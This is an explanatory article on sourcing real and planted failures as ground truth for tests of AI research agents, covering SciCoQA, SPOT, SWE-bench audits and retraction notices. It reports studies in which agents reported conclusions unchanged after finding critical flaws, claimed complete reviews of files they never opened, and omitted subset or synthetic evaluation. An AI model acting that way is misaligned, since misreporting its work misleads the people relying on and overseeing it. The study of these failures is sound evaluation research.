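# Real and planted failures as ground truth for testing research agents

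## What a failure-recognition test needs from its ground truth

A research agent is an AI system that carries out steps of research itself, such as writing code, running experiments, and analysing and reporting the results. Most research agents today run on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with access to files and a code interpreter. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, count a system as a research agent if it executes at least one stage of research and if the system, not a human, selects the next action within that stage. Their definition covers both an agent that only proposes hypotheses and one that goes from an idea to a finished manuscript.

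Research often fails in ways that are not obvious. The code runs and produces results, but the conclusion does not follow, perhaps because the baseline does not work or because test data leaked into training. Failure recognition means noticing such problems in one's own work or someone else's and reporting them. Agents that can run experiments do not necessarily have this skill. In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents debugged their experiments and managed computing resources without human help, yet could not effectively backtrack from failing approaches.

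Some of the most important failures are ones that users don't suspect and so don't ask about. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes automated "AI scientist" systems whose final papers did not always disclose that the evaluation had run on a subset of the data or on synthetic data. Checking afterwards is often hard because, of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% release their code but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

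The ground truth for a test of failure recognition must record which items contain a failure and what each failure is. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) separates reported numbers that no run produced from numbers that a run did produce but that a paper attributes to the wrong experiment, metric or run. These two errors have different causes and remedies. If the answer key labels both only as "wrong number", scoring cannot show whether the agent found the right problem.

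Test builders can get such answers from two main sources, real failures and planted ones. Real failures arose in actual work, and someone later collected them from bug fixes, retractions or abandoned experiments. Planted failures, also called seeds, are flaws the builder deliberately adds to sound work.

### Three forms of test

In a review test, the agent reads others' finished work and reports what is wrong with it. The ground truth can be real or planted failures. In *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026), a model receives a scientific paper and its code and must list the places where the two disagree. The answer key contains 92 real discrepancies, drawn from reproduction reports and GitHub issues, and 543 that a language model planted. In *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026), a model judges which of two versions of an experiment plan is sounder, one faithful to a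 published paper and the other with a planted flaw.

An inherited-project test gives the agent a codebase or dataset that already contains a failure, and asks it to do some other job. The failure can be planted, or it can be a real one in a version of the project from before somebody fixed it. Agents also encounter such failures outside tests. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports runs in which agents found mistakes in their operator's own setup and documented them instead of exploiting them. For example, one agent noticed that its local verifier contained unfilled placeholders and crashed. These runs show that agents sometimes report failures unprompted, but not how often, because mistakes that no agent reported are missing from the list.

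Ground truth is harder to get for testing whether an agent can judge its own run, because the failure has to be an on-policy error, meaning one that the model under test made in its own work. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, had eight combinations of model and supporting software work through 100 research tasks, each ending in a self-review and a final report. Experts labelled the failures in 50 of the 800 runs, and a judging agent calibrated against their labels labelled all 800. By these labels, the agent identified a critical flaw during its self-review in 82.5% of the runs and then reported its conclusion unrevised. One agent diagnosed its broken baseline, did not make the one-line fix, and opened its abstract with the wrong claim. The figure calls for some caution because Fei and colleagues consider labels that depend on judging an agent's self-monitoring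 less certain than labels based on a contradiction between files.

Their result also means that anyone who builds a test of this form must decide whether an agent has recognised a failure when the flaw appears in its notes but not in its abstract. The agent noticed the flaw, but a reader of the abstract would never know. Scoring the notes and the conclusion separately seems the only honest solution.

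A test of the agent's own work can use real failures. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao et al., 2026) collects 212 pairs of changes to open-source software in which the later change repaired a defect that the earlier one had introduced. The agent gets the earlier task without being told about the defect, and the tests from the later repair are then run on its code. This measures whether the agent avoids a mistake that a human made, which is not quite recognition, because an agent that happens to write the code differently passes without having noticed anything. Planted failures work even less well here. A test builder can alter an agent's files halfway through a run, but the agent did not make that error, so the item really tests its work on an inherited project.

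### Asking about errors, and not asking

Asking an agent directly about errors is a large hint that there may be something to find, and the results from Patel and colleagues indicate how much such a hint can help. Across eleven models, agents completed the stated task in 60.7% of cases on average, but completed it and avoided the later defect in only 14.8%. When five of the models were also given a description of the defect and asked to repair it, they succeeded 91.2% of the time, compared with 19.9% without the description.

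A general instruction to consider edge cases and unstated details fell in between, but not reliably. It raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from about 25% to 33% and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 18% to 32%, but the score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 17% to 14%. These scores measure avoiding and repairing bugs in ordinary software, so the exact gaps may not hold for research, though the direction probably does. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) examined the checks that agents write for their own programs. In four of five domains, the checks missed half or more of the failures, although these were detectable from the same execution records.

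Direct questions are still useful because they are easy to score and establish whether an agent has an ability at all. But a good score on them is weak evidence that the agent would use the ability in ordinary work, and only an unprompted report shows that.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a test has 100 items, of which 40 contain a known failure and 60 are sound. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of the 40 failures that the system finds. The false-alarm rate is the share of the 60 sound items that it reports as failures. Precision is the share of its reported failures that are real. Four hypothetical systems might score as follows.

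| System | Failed items reported (of 40) | Sound items reported (of 60) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 24 | 6 | 60% | 10% | 24/30 = 80% |
| Suspicious | 36 | 30 | 90% | 50% | 36/66 = 55% |
| Flags everything | 40 | 60 | 100% | 100% | 40/100 = 40% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | undefined |

The system that flags everything has a perfect detection rate and is useless. Real models do behave this way. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, asked models to judge 1,099 research proposals, 458 of low and 641 of high soundness according to peer reviewers' scores. When the prompt told the OpenAI model GPT-5.4 to default to "low" unless a proposal was clearly strong, it rejected all 458 weak proposals and all 641 good ones. Its precision was then 42%, which is simply the share of weak proposals in the set. Under a neutral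 prompt the same model had a detection rate of 65% and a false-alarm rate of 25%. (Ho and colleagues treat soundness as the positive class, so a "false positive" in their paper is a missed failure and not a false alarm.)

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models frequently judge correct code to be faulty. Asking for more thorough criticism does not solve this, since the paper also found that more detailed prompts can make it worse.

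Precision also depends on the share of items that are failures. Suppose the selective system from the table is tested on 1,000 items, of which only 50 are failures. At unchanged rates, it reports 30 of the 50 failures and 95 of the 950 sound items, so its precision drops from 80% to 24%. A test in which 40% of the items are failures will therefore overstate the precision of any system meant for a setting where failures are rarer.

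All this assumes that the items treated as sound really are sound. The best candidate is a clean twin, the same item without the flaw, because the two then differ in nothing else. But a complaint about an item with no known flaw is not always a false alarm. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) reports a test with 65 planted defects and 69 defect-free controls. The pipeline's checks stopped 64 of the 65 defects, but the reviewing agents also objected to some of the controls, and most of those objections identified real weaknesses. Baumgärtner and Gurevych found the same when they checked 224 reports, on 20 papers, that matched nothing in their answer key. The reports were correct 94.1% of the time for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.7% of the time for OpenAI's GPT-5.

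A hit needs checking as well, because a system can reject a flawed item for the wrong reason. In the astrophysics test, one reviewing agent rejected 46 defects, and in 44 of those cases its stated reason named the planted defect. A miss may mean that the agent never read the relevant lines. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, planted defects in sets of files and recorded whether every line needed to see each defect had passed through the agent's tools. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not open every file in its brief, and in 80.4% of these incomplete runs it claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. A scorer who had only the agent's final report would often mistake an unread file for a failure of judgement.

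### One leak from two sources

Researchers train a machine learning model on one part of the data and test it on another part that they hold back. If information from the test data gets into training, the test score comes out too high. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) describes preprocessing leakage, a common form of this problem in which the researcher transforms the training and test data together. The fix is to learn the transformation from the training data alone.

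*(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* found this mistake in published research on predicting civil wars. Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Some form of leakage invalidated the main findings of their paper and of three others on the same subject.

A reanalysis exposed that leak, but bug fixes perhaps expose leaks more often. For example, someone writes a script in good faith and publishes the score, and months later a colleague moves the imputation to after the split into training and test data. A collector of real failures can use the version before the fix as the failed item and the version after it as the clean twin, provided the fix changed nothing else important. The collector can learn what was wrong from the note attached to the fix.

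To plant the same leak, the builder starts with a sound codebase, the host, that splits the data before imputing. The builder moves the imputation ahead of the split, reruns the experiment so that the reported score matches the altered code, and keeps the original as the clean twin. An agent that opens the script sees the same misplaced lines whether the leak is real or planted, but everything around those lines can differ.

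### Four properties at stake

Realism is how closely the failures in a test resemble those in actual research in kind, difficulty and how deeply they are embedded in the surrounding work. The civil-war leak is real by definition, but any collection of real failures includes only those that somebody found. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their own set.

The certainty of a label depends on the oracle, which is whatever decides that an item has failed (a test suite, a rerun, an author's notice or an expert). Planting a flaw does not guarantee a correct label, because the edit may turn out to be harmless. Ebadian and colleagues estimated from human validation of a sample that 86% of the items in *Tampered ML* are valid.

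Contamination means the model was trained on the failure, its correction or the original work, or can look them up during the test. Published corrections are an obvious risk. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026), several agents reproduced a project's publicly listed issues before searching on their own.

An artificial signature is a feature that makes a planted failure detectable but is unrelated to the flaw itself, such as a comment that no longer matches the line below it. Ebadian and colleagues screen their items for such cues.

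### Failures that are neither collected nor planted

On-policy errors don't fit neatly into either source. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents build software in stages, each starting from the code the agent left at the end of the previous one. Agents introduced bugs by accident and rarely noticed them later. They noticed an earlier error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. The agent at a later stage encounters such a bug as part of an inherited project, even though the same model wrote it.

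Bugs that an agent makes in its own runs are useful test material because they are its actual mistakes, have no published correction while they are fresh, and carry no traces of planting. They are hard to label, though. No maintainer has fixed them, so the builder needs hidden tests or an expert to establish that anything is wrong. They also make agents harder to compare. Two agents that judge their own runs face different errors, and the more careful one may face fewer and subtler errors, which can make its detection rate look worse. One remedy is to give one agent's errors to all the others, but this tests how well they review or inherit another agent's work instead of how well they judge their own.

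A builder can also mix the sources by putting a historical bug back into code that has since been fixed. The mistake is real, but its placement is artificial, and the old lines may stand out if the surrounding code has changed.

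## Collecting failures from bug fixes, code issues and reproduction reports

On GitHub, a widely used site for hosting code, users report problems in public posts called issues, and a developer who fixes a problem often proposes the change as a pull request linked to the issue. Each saved change is a commit that anyone can undo, so a collector of real failures can find the issue, the broken code and the fix in one place. Reproduction reports, in which researchers try to repeat a published result and write up what happened, provide far fewer failures but usually more explanation.

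Collecting a failure takes the same steps whatever the source. The collector finds a fix or complaint, goes back to the state before the fix, isolates the lines at fault, confirms the fault with an oracle, and writes a description that a scorer can use. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) defines a bug as a codebase that functions incorrectly, a description of how the fault shows up in use, and tests that can verify a repair. It reports that the builders of R2E-Gym, a training set for coding agents, produced all three almost automatically. They reversed commits in Python projects, looked for tests that fail on the old version and pass on the new one, and had a language model write the description from the code change and the failed tests.

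Research code often has no such tests. A script that normalises data differently from its paper runs without errors, and nothing in the codebase checks it against the paper. SciCoQA, the set of mismatches between papers and code, had to use other oracles, and its records show how much material was lost at each step.

### From 10,636 issues to 42 items

Baumgärtner and Gurevych started from codebases published between 2020 and 2025 whose GitHub description or homepage field links to a paper. They downloaded every issue and used a small language model, Qwen3 4B, to flag those that reported a mismatch between paper and code. They then read the flagged issues themselves.

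The researchers' other source was reproduction papers from the ML Reproducibility Challenge and the reproducibility tracks of two information retrieval conferences. They kept only reports that reproduce a single open-access paper with public code. GPT-5 extracted possible mismatches, and the researchers again filtered them by hand.

Finally, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 each received the paper, the code and the original complaint, and judged whether the mismatch was real. The researchers decided the cases where the models disagreed.

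| Stage | GitHub issues | Reproduction papers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | 10,636 issues from 1,890 codebases | 171 papers |
| Candidates picked out by a language model | 232 | 132 |
| Left after manual filtering | 59 | 65 |
| Left after the final check | 42 | 50 |

Reproduction papers yielded one usable item for every three or four papers, compared with one for every 253 issues. However, there are few reproduction papers.

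Manual filtering removed candidates that did not fit the definition, as intended. The first automatic step is riskier because people read only the 232 issues that the small model selected, so any real mismatch it missed was lost. The final check removed 32 of the 124 mismatches that the researchers had already accepted by hand. Baumgärtner and Gurevych wanted a strict filter because they valued label certainty over dataset size. But the two models that did the checking are also among those tested, and a mismatch that neither could confirm, even when given the complaint, may be the kind that a hard test needs. An expert should probably read the joint rejections before the builder discards them.

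Both the paper and the code have to be restored to their state before the fix, because authors revise both. Baumgärtner and Gurevych used the preprint version and the commit that were current when the issue or reproduction report appeared. Otherwise, an author's later correction could remove a mismatch that the answer key still listed, and an agent that correctly reported no mismatch would lose a point.

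Preparing the material can also add faults. The researchers converted each paper from PDF to plain text, and the conversion dropped a term from one formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the resulting mismatch, which did not exist in the original paper.

For the answer key, the two checking models each wrote a three-to-eight-sentence description of what the paper says, what the code does and where they differ. A judging model counted an agent's report as a hit if it matched either description. It reached the same verdict with both descriptions in 97.7% of cases, so the wording of the key made little difference.

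### What "real" means in SciCoQA

Baumgärtner and Gurevych define a paper-code discrepancy as a conflict between the method in the paper and the method in the code that is serious enough that the code does not faithfully reproduce the paper. Of the 92 real discrepancies, 51 are differences, where the code does something other than what the paper describes. Another 29 are paper omissions, where the code contains an important component that the paper leaves out. In one, the code applies batch normalisation, a rescaling step between the layers of a neural network, but the paper never mentions it. The remaining 12 are code omissions, where the code lacks a step that the paper describes. One paper describes training image classifiers on a mixture of original and artificially altered images, but the released code trains only on the altered ones.

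The definition excludes three things:

- bugs, since they have nothing to do with what the paper describes
- default settings that differ from the paper, if a user can select the paper's settings
- routine engineering details, such as adding a tiny number to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Leaving out bugs greatly limits what the set can test. For example, a paper may report filling in missing values, and its code may do so before splitting the data, causing a leak like the one in the civil-war research. The result is invalid, but there may be no discrepancy between the paper and the code.

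A paper that doesn't mention its use of batch normalisation is incomplete, but its conclusion may still hold, because the reported numbers came from code that included the step. Some of the codebases are other people's reimplementations. Baumgärtner and Gurevych kept these because researchers might build on them, but a mismatch in a reimplementation is not evidence against the published result.

"Real" here means that somebody reported a mismatch and the checks confirmed it. The mismatch may not undermine the paper's conclusion, and finding out will often take a rerun. A builder who wants to use these items to test whether an agent recognises failed research needs to add a label for whether the mismatch undermines the conclusion.

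The kind of failure also depends on the source. Only 4 of the 42 discrepancies from GitHub are paper omissions, compared with 25 of the 50 from reproduction papers. Perhaps people who repeat a whole experiment are more likely to run into an undocumented step needed to make it work. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 59.5% of the GitHub discrepancies but only 36.0% of those from reproduction papers. All 92 are real, so a single detection rate for real failures depends heavily on how many came from each source.

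### Reports and fixes that are something else

The word "fix" is a poor guide to whether a commit repairs a relevant bug. Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, collected bugs in software agents built with seven popular libraries. For each library, they read 100 commits containing the word "fix" and identified between 12 and 36 bugs, for a total of 142 from 700 commits. Some of the other commits may have repaired real problems outside the agents they were studying.

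Complaints also have to be read and filtered. Islam and colleagues found 2,929 posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and kept 951 after removing irrelevant posts, plain questions, duplicates and posts with too little code. The two annotators agreed only slightly at first on what kind of bug each post described, and reached near-complete agreement after repeated rounds of discussion.

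Finished collections contain such errors too. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2024) compared five published collections of deep-learning faults with the posts and commits they came from. Of 73 Stack Overflow entries in one collection, 20 were how-to questions and 18 concerned programming interfaces or incompatible software versions. In Defects4ML, a collection of 100 faults, seven entries contained no bug, because the "buggy" and "fixed" versions were identical or differed only in variable names and print statements. In another entry the two versions were swapped, so an agent that judged both correctly would be scored as having missed a bug and raised a false alarm.

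A genuine fix can be a poor basis for a clean twin if it changes several things at once. In the 305 faults that Jahangirova and colleagues analysed in full, 38% involved more than one change to the model, its data or its training, and one involved 13. The collectors introduced some of these changes themselves. In one case, a Stack Overflow user's digit-recognition model was 10% accurate. The accepted answer pointed to a likely typo that made the code rescale the training labels instead of the test data. Correcting it raised accuracy to 95%. The collection's "fixed" version also changes two activation functions and the batch size, none of which the answer suggested, and one of the new functions is unsuitable for telling ten digits apart. An agent that objected to that function would be right, but the scorer would record a false alarm.

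The size of a change is an easy first check, because larger changes leave more room for edits unrelated to the fault, though they don't always contain them. In the comparison by Sonwane and colleagues, changes in SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks screened by experts, touch 1.2 files on average, with a net change of 5.6 lines. Those in R2E-Gym touch 2.6 files, with a net change of 36 lines. The surest way to isolate the fault is to undo the parts of a fix one at a time, rerun the code, and keep the part whose removal brings the symptom back. If the model takes days to train, these reruns may take too long to be worthwhile for one item.

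### How many machine-learning faults survive a check

Jahangirova and colleagues also asked whether the faults in these collections are the ones developers actually had. They set four conditions: the faulty code has to match its source, the fix has to match the one in the source, the training data has to be the data the source mentions, and that data has to be realistic.

Only 47 of the 305 faults, or 15.4%, met all four. The faulty code matched its source in 52.8% of cases and the fix in 72.8%, but both matched in only 41.6%. (These figures come from a revised version of the study. Later papers often quote the earlier version, in which 18.5% of the faults were realistic.)

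Some of the mismatches changed the problem completely. One Stack Overflow user had a model that predicted the toxicity of chemicals and returned zero whenever the correct value was negative. The collectors did not have the dataset, so they took the target values the user had posted as an illustration, split them into eight columns and trained on those. This left out the input features, so the model was no longer learning the original task. In other cases, collectors cut the number of training rounds or the amount of data in the faulty version, which adds another cause of poor performance besides the original fault.

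Stack Overflow supplied 84% of the faults, and its posts often lack the full code and data, so the collectors had to fill in what was missing. Researchers often put a model on GitHub only once it works well, so its intermediate mistakes never appear there. Jahangirova and colleagues conclude that inventing the missing parts comes close to planting faults by hand. A builder who uses such a collection for real failures may therefore unknowingly get many planted ones.

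They then tried to reproduce 90 faults, dropping the data conditions for one collection of faults about array shapes, where realistic data matters less. Their check is a good model for failures that lower a score without crashing anything. They ran the faulty and fixed versions 20 times each and required the worst fixed run to be at least as good as the best faulty run, with a statistically significant and non-negligible improvement. Of the 90 faults, 49 passed the checks for their type, and 46 of those behaved the same way in every run. Of the 29 candidates from Defects4ML, nine showed no significant difference between versions, and in two more the fixed version did worse.

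These reproduction failures matter for labels because it is hard to call it a miss when an agent inspects an item whose fault has no measurable effect and reports nothing wrong.

To build *AIFaultBench*, Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2026) began with 977,172 closed issues from 3,289 AI projects on GitHub and sampled 1,000 bug reports. They kept the 770 that contained enough information and were not support questions or feature requests. They spent at most three hours on each bug and counted it as reproduced only if three runs in a row showed the reported failure. A crash had to produce the same error message, and for a silent bug the numbers had to be within 5% of the reported value.

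Of the 770 reported bugs, 652 (84.7%) were reproduced. Another 46 needed hardware, data, credentials or other resources that were unavailable, and the remaining 72 either did not show the reported behaviour or were affected by changed software versions or randomness. The whole collection took about 1,640 person-hours, or roughly two and a half hours for each reproduced bug.

The high success rate applies to reports that the researchers had already selected for their detail. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which only 3.48% of GitHub issues about deep-learning faults were reproducible. Anyone collecting failures from unfiltered issues should expect a rate closer to that.

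Automation may reduce the work of reproducing bugs. In *RepGen* (Shah, Rahman and Khomh, 2026), a language model explores the codebase, writes a script to trigger the reported bug and revises the script until it works. The tool reproduced 85 of 106 deep-learning bugs.

A paired test needs a faulty version and a sound one, but reproducing a symptom shows only that the old version fails. The AIFaultBench paper warns that its evidence does not guarantee that a repair is correct, so anyone who uses its linked fixes as the sound versions would have to test them separately.

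### Tests that reject correct code

When a project has tests, they seem like the ideal way to check a fix. SWE-bench, a well-known set of coding tasks, relies on them entirely. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that each task comes from a GitHub issue that developers have since fixed in one of 12 Python projects. Some tests fail before the fix and pass after it. Others pass both times and check that the repair hasn't broken anything else. The model has to repair the code from the issue alone, without access to any of these tests.

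The tests that accompany a bug fix were written for that particular fix, and they may reject others that work equally well. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the flawed tasks from SWE-bench. It had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and they found that 59.4% of the audited tasks still had serious problems in the tests or the task description. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected many working solutions.

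OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Tasks with broken tests are likely to end up in that group, so the share of bad tasks in the full set of 500 is probably well below 59.4%. But the audit found about 82 bad tasks, so the share is at least about 16%.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. In July 2026 it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the set's tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the whole set that estimated 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. Some tests require the exact class names that the original developers chose, which no one could infer from the issue. The two estimates differ, perhaps because a task can be faulty without being unsolvable,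 but either would be a serious error rate for an answer key.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* (2026) attributes the problems to the tasks being taken from real software projects. Developers write issues for colleagues who know the code and write tests to protect the solution they picked, so neither was designed to assess coding ability.

A narrow test is especially harmful when a builder uses it to label an agent's own work. An agent might write a correct solution under a different class name and report that it works. The solution then fails the hidden test, so the answer key wrongly records a failure that the agent did not recognise. The more accurately an agent judges its own work, the more such errors will count against it. Before using a test suite as an oracle, a builder should at least have someone write a second correct solution for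 a sample of tasks and check whether it passes.

### Failures that nobody reported

Even a collection with perfect labels contains only failures that someone noticed, could explain and made public. SciCoQA gives some idea of how many are missing. For 20 of its papers, Baumgärtner and Gurevych combined the reported discrepancies with those that three models found and the researchers confirmed. This gave 129 discrepancies, or more than six per paper, compared with 92 in 72 papers for the whole collection. The 20 papers come from two fields that the researchers know well and may not be typical. But the true number for these papers is, if anything, higher, because the count leaves out any discrepancies that both the human reporters and the models missed.

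Unreported failures are not necessarily harder to find than reported ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not one of the three models, found 50.4% of the 129 discrepancies in the larger set, close to the 46.7% it found of the 92 that people had reported. Perhaps nobody had looked at many of these papers carefully enough. The comparison is inconclusive, though, because a discrepancy that no human reported could enter the larger set only if a model had found it.

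Whole fields are nearly absent from these sources. Baumgärtner and Gurevych also searched GitHub for code linked to biomedical papers and found very few issues that reported discrepancies between paper and code. They found no usable reproducibility tracks outside computer science. This doesn't show that biomedical code matches its papers better, because computer science has more places where people report discrepancies.

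The filters that make a collection usable narrow it further. Shah and colleagues required each project to have at least 500 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) and ten closed issues. The code behind a typical paper, which a few people download and nobody maintains, would rarely qualify. They also gave a report credit for including error messages and steps to reproduce the problem. A crash produces an error message, but a leak that inflates a score does not, and the person who benefits from the score has little reason to investigate.

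Public failure reports may also be declining in number and quality because, as Islam and colleagues note, agent developers now tend to take their problems to AI chatbots instead of public forums.

Interviews with developers have revealed types of deep-learning fault that did not appear on GitHub or Stack Overflow. Jahangirova and colleagues therefore suggest recording developers while they build a model, to capture mistakes before anyone fixes them. They expect such studies to be very expensive.

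## Collecting failures from corrections, withdrawals and retractions

Most fields have nothing like GitHub's public record of bugs, but journals and preprint servers publish notices when something turns out to be wrong with a paper. Many of these notices don't establish that the paper contains an error a reader could find, so not all of them are reliable labels, even though authors or editors vouch for most of them.

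### What each notice certifies

Authors use an erratum to correct part of an article that otherwise stands. A journal retracts an article to tell readers not to rely on it at all. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) explains that a journal may retract because serious flaws invalidate the findings or because of misconduct such as fabrication or plagiarism. The retracted article usually stays online with the notice attached. Occasionally a publisher removes it completely, so it can't be used in a test.

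Oppenlaender uses "withdrawal" for an author's request to stop a paper before a journal publishes it, but on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without peer review, authors can withdraw a paper that is already public. They usually leave a short comment giving the reason.

PubPeer is a website where readers comment on published papers, often anonymously. A remark there is only an allegation until somebody confirms it.

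| Notice | Who writes it | What it certifies | Does it locate an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratum | The authors, through the journal | Part of the article was wrong | Usually, since it has to state the correction |
| arXiv withdrawal comment | The authors | The authors no longer stand by the paper, for whatever reason | Sometimes |
| PubPeer remark | Any reader | A reader suspects a problem | Often, but without confirmation |
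| Journal retraction | The journal, with or without the authors | Readers should not rely on the article | Sometimes, if the reason is an error |

Errata probably show most precisely where errors are, but the errors tend to be less serious. One materials-science paper, for example, had several mislabelled samples in its text and figures, none of which affected the conclusions. An agent that finds such a mistake has read carefully but has not recognised failed research.

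### Retracted papers with no error to find

The science in a plagiarised paper may be sound. Fabricated data can be internally consistent, and when they are, an agent cannot detect the fabrication from the paper alone. If a test counts such papers as failures, it will penalise an agent that reads them carefully and finds nothing wrong.

Excluding retractions for fraud does not leave only honest errors. *Retractions Revisited* (2026) used language models to sort 16,663 retraction notices by reason, and the models attributed 1,540 to fraud. The "not fraud" category mixes honest errors with plagiarism, authorship problems and publishers' own mistakes, and a third category holds unclear notices.

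The Retraction Watch database, the largest public catalogue of retractions, allows finer filtering because it has 111 reason codes, and one paper can have several. Some codes record only procedure, such as an investigation by the journal, so a collector still has to read the notices. Retractions are also sometimes reversed. The database lists 98 reinstatements among the ten publishers that Oppenlaender studied.

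Reasons for retraction vary greatly by publisher. Of the 354 retractions by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major publisher of computer science, 98.3% relate to a single incident. Its record lists no retractions for misconduct, plagiarism or concerns about data. Someone looking for a range of failed computing research would find very little there.

Withdrawals from arXiv need the same care, because authors also withdraw papers for reasons other than error. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) uses 26 mathematics papers whose authors withdrew them because the result was already known. The proofs may well be correct, so an agent that checks only for errors would be right to pass these papers.

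### Building SPOT

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, May 2025) introduced SPOT, a test that shows how much filtering these notices need. Its first source was WithdrarXiv, a dataset of about 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers with their authors' comments, from which Son and colleagues took only papers in the category for critical errors. The other source was PubPeer, where they collected papers along with the whole discussion of each.

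OpenAI's GPT-4o first kept comments that pointed clearly to a section, figure, equation or table, which left 1,855 papers from WithdrarXiv and 25,378 from PubPeer. It then removed errors that a reader could find only with outside material, such as the original code or another paper containing the same image. The researchers also dropped papers from before 2024, because models might have been trained on them. These steps left 58 papers from WithdrarXiv and 215 from PubPeer.

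The next check was whether an original author had admitted the mistake. For PubPeer remarks, the admission had to appear in an author's reply. For arXiv papers, the withdrawal itself counted as an admission. Members of the research team then confirmed that each error could be identified from the paper alone and was still visible in the archived PDF, and a second group audited all the annotations.

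The final set has 83 papers with 91 errors, of which 59 led to errata and 32 to retractions or withdrawals. The process is strict, so the labels are probably as certain as public notices allow. But requiring authors to admit an error excludes real errors that they deny or never respond to.

The errors in SPOT are not very typical of failed experiments. Of the 91 errors, 37 are mistakes in equations or proofs, 27 are duplicated or manipulated figures, and 18 are mismatched values. Only four concern statistics and two concern the experimental set-up. Son and colleagues limited the number of duplicated figures, which would otherwise have dominated the set. SPOT therefore tests mainly whether a model can check a proof or compare images, and a good score would not show that an agent can recognise a badly designed experiment.

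As in SciCoQA, converting the PDFs introduced errors. In an early trial on one mathematics paper, both OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported these conversion errors as the authors' mistakes. After the researchers improved the conversion, o3 reported no errors in the paper, although its authors had withdrawn it over a hidden assumption.

### SPOT's scoring and the 2025 results

The model receives the whole paper, including its figures, and lists every error it finds with a location and a description. A listed error is a hit if its location matches one in the answer key and a judging model classifies both descriptions as concerning the same error. Every other listed error is a false alarm.

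Son and colleagues ran ten models eight times each. The best, o3, found 21.1% of the errors on average, and 6.1% of its reports matched one of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the second most, 10.1%, and 3.1% of its reports matched.

The models seldom found the same errors from one run to the next. A single run of o3 found roughly a fifth of the errors, but four runs together found 37.8%. A builder who runs an agent once on a set of this size should therefore expect a noisy score.

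The average also hides large differences between kinds of error. Over four runs, o3 found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors but none of the duplicated figures. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a much weaker model overall, found 44.4% of the duplicated figures.

### Newer scores on part of SPOT

These results are for models from early 2025. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey, still cites them as evidence that models are poor at verification, but newer models do much better on at least some of the errors.

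*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 26 of SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers, which contain 29 equation and proof errors. In a single pass, the model found 16 of the errors (55.2%). Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which runs on the same model, found 26 (89.7%). The tool divides a paper into segments, uses more computing on the difficult ones, and merges the reports into one review.

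Jayaram and colleagues list these scores next to the original 21.1%, but they partly acknowledge that the three scores are not comparable. The 21.1% covers all kinds of error, including the figures on which o3 scored zero. The original grading was also stricter. The new grader accepted any logically equivalent description, and a human checked each decision.

The tool uses Google search to check its findings, so anyone repeating the test should block access to the withdrawal notices. The results include no precision figure for this test, so it isn't clear how many wrong complaints the tool made alongside the 26 hits.

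### A larger set of withdrawn papers

Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, built a larger set, WithdrarXiv-Check, from the same source. They began with the 6,018 papers in WithdrarXiv's category for critical errors. Many of the withdrawal comments mention only "some mistakes", so they used a language model to select the papers whose comments clearly specified the error, which left 2,190.

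The researchers then read these cases and kept 1,225. They removed duplicates, papers in other languages and a group of comments that all blamed a sign error in equation 1, apparently copied from an old arXiv template. They also removed errors that a reader was unlikely to detect from the paper, such as bugs in code or unreliable raw data. Leaving these out makes sense for testing a model that sees only the paper, but a research agent with access to code and data ought to find them. About half of the papers are in mathematics and more than a quarter are in physics.

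A model could report up to five problems in each of the 245 test papers. A report counted as correct only if two judging models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed that it matched the author's comment. By this rule, o3 found the stated error in 48.2% of papers, compared with 21.1% on SPOT. The two test sets contain different errors and are scored differently, so the gap is weak evidence about either set.

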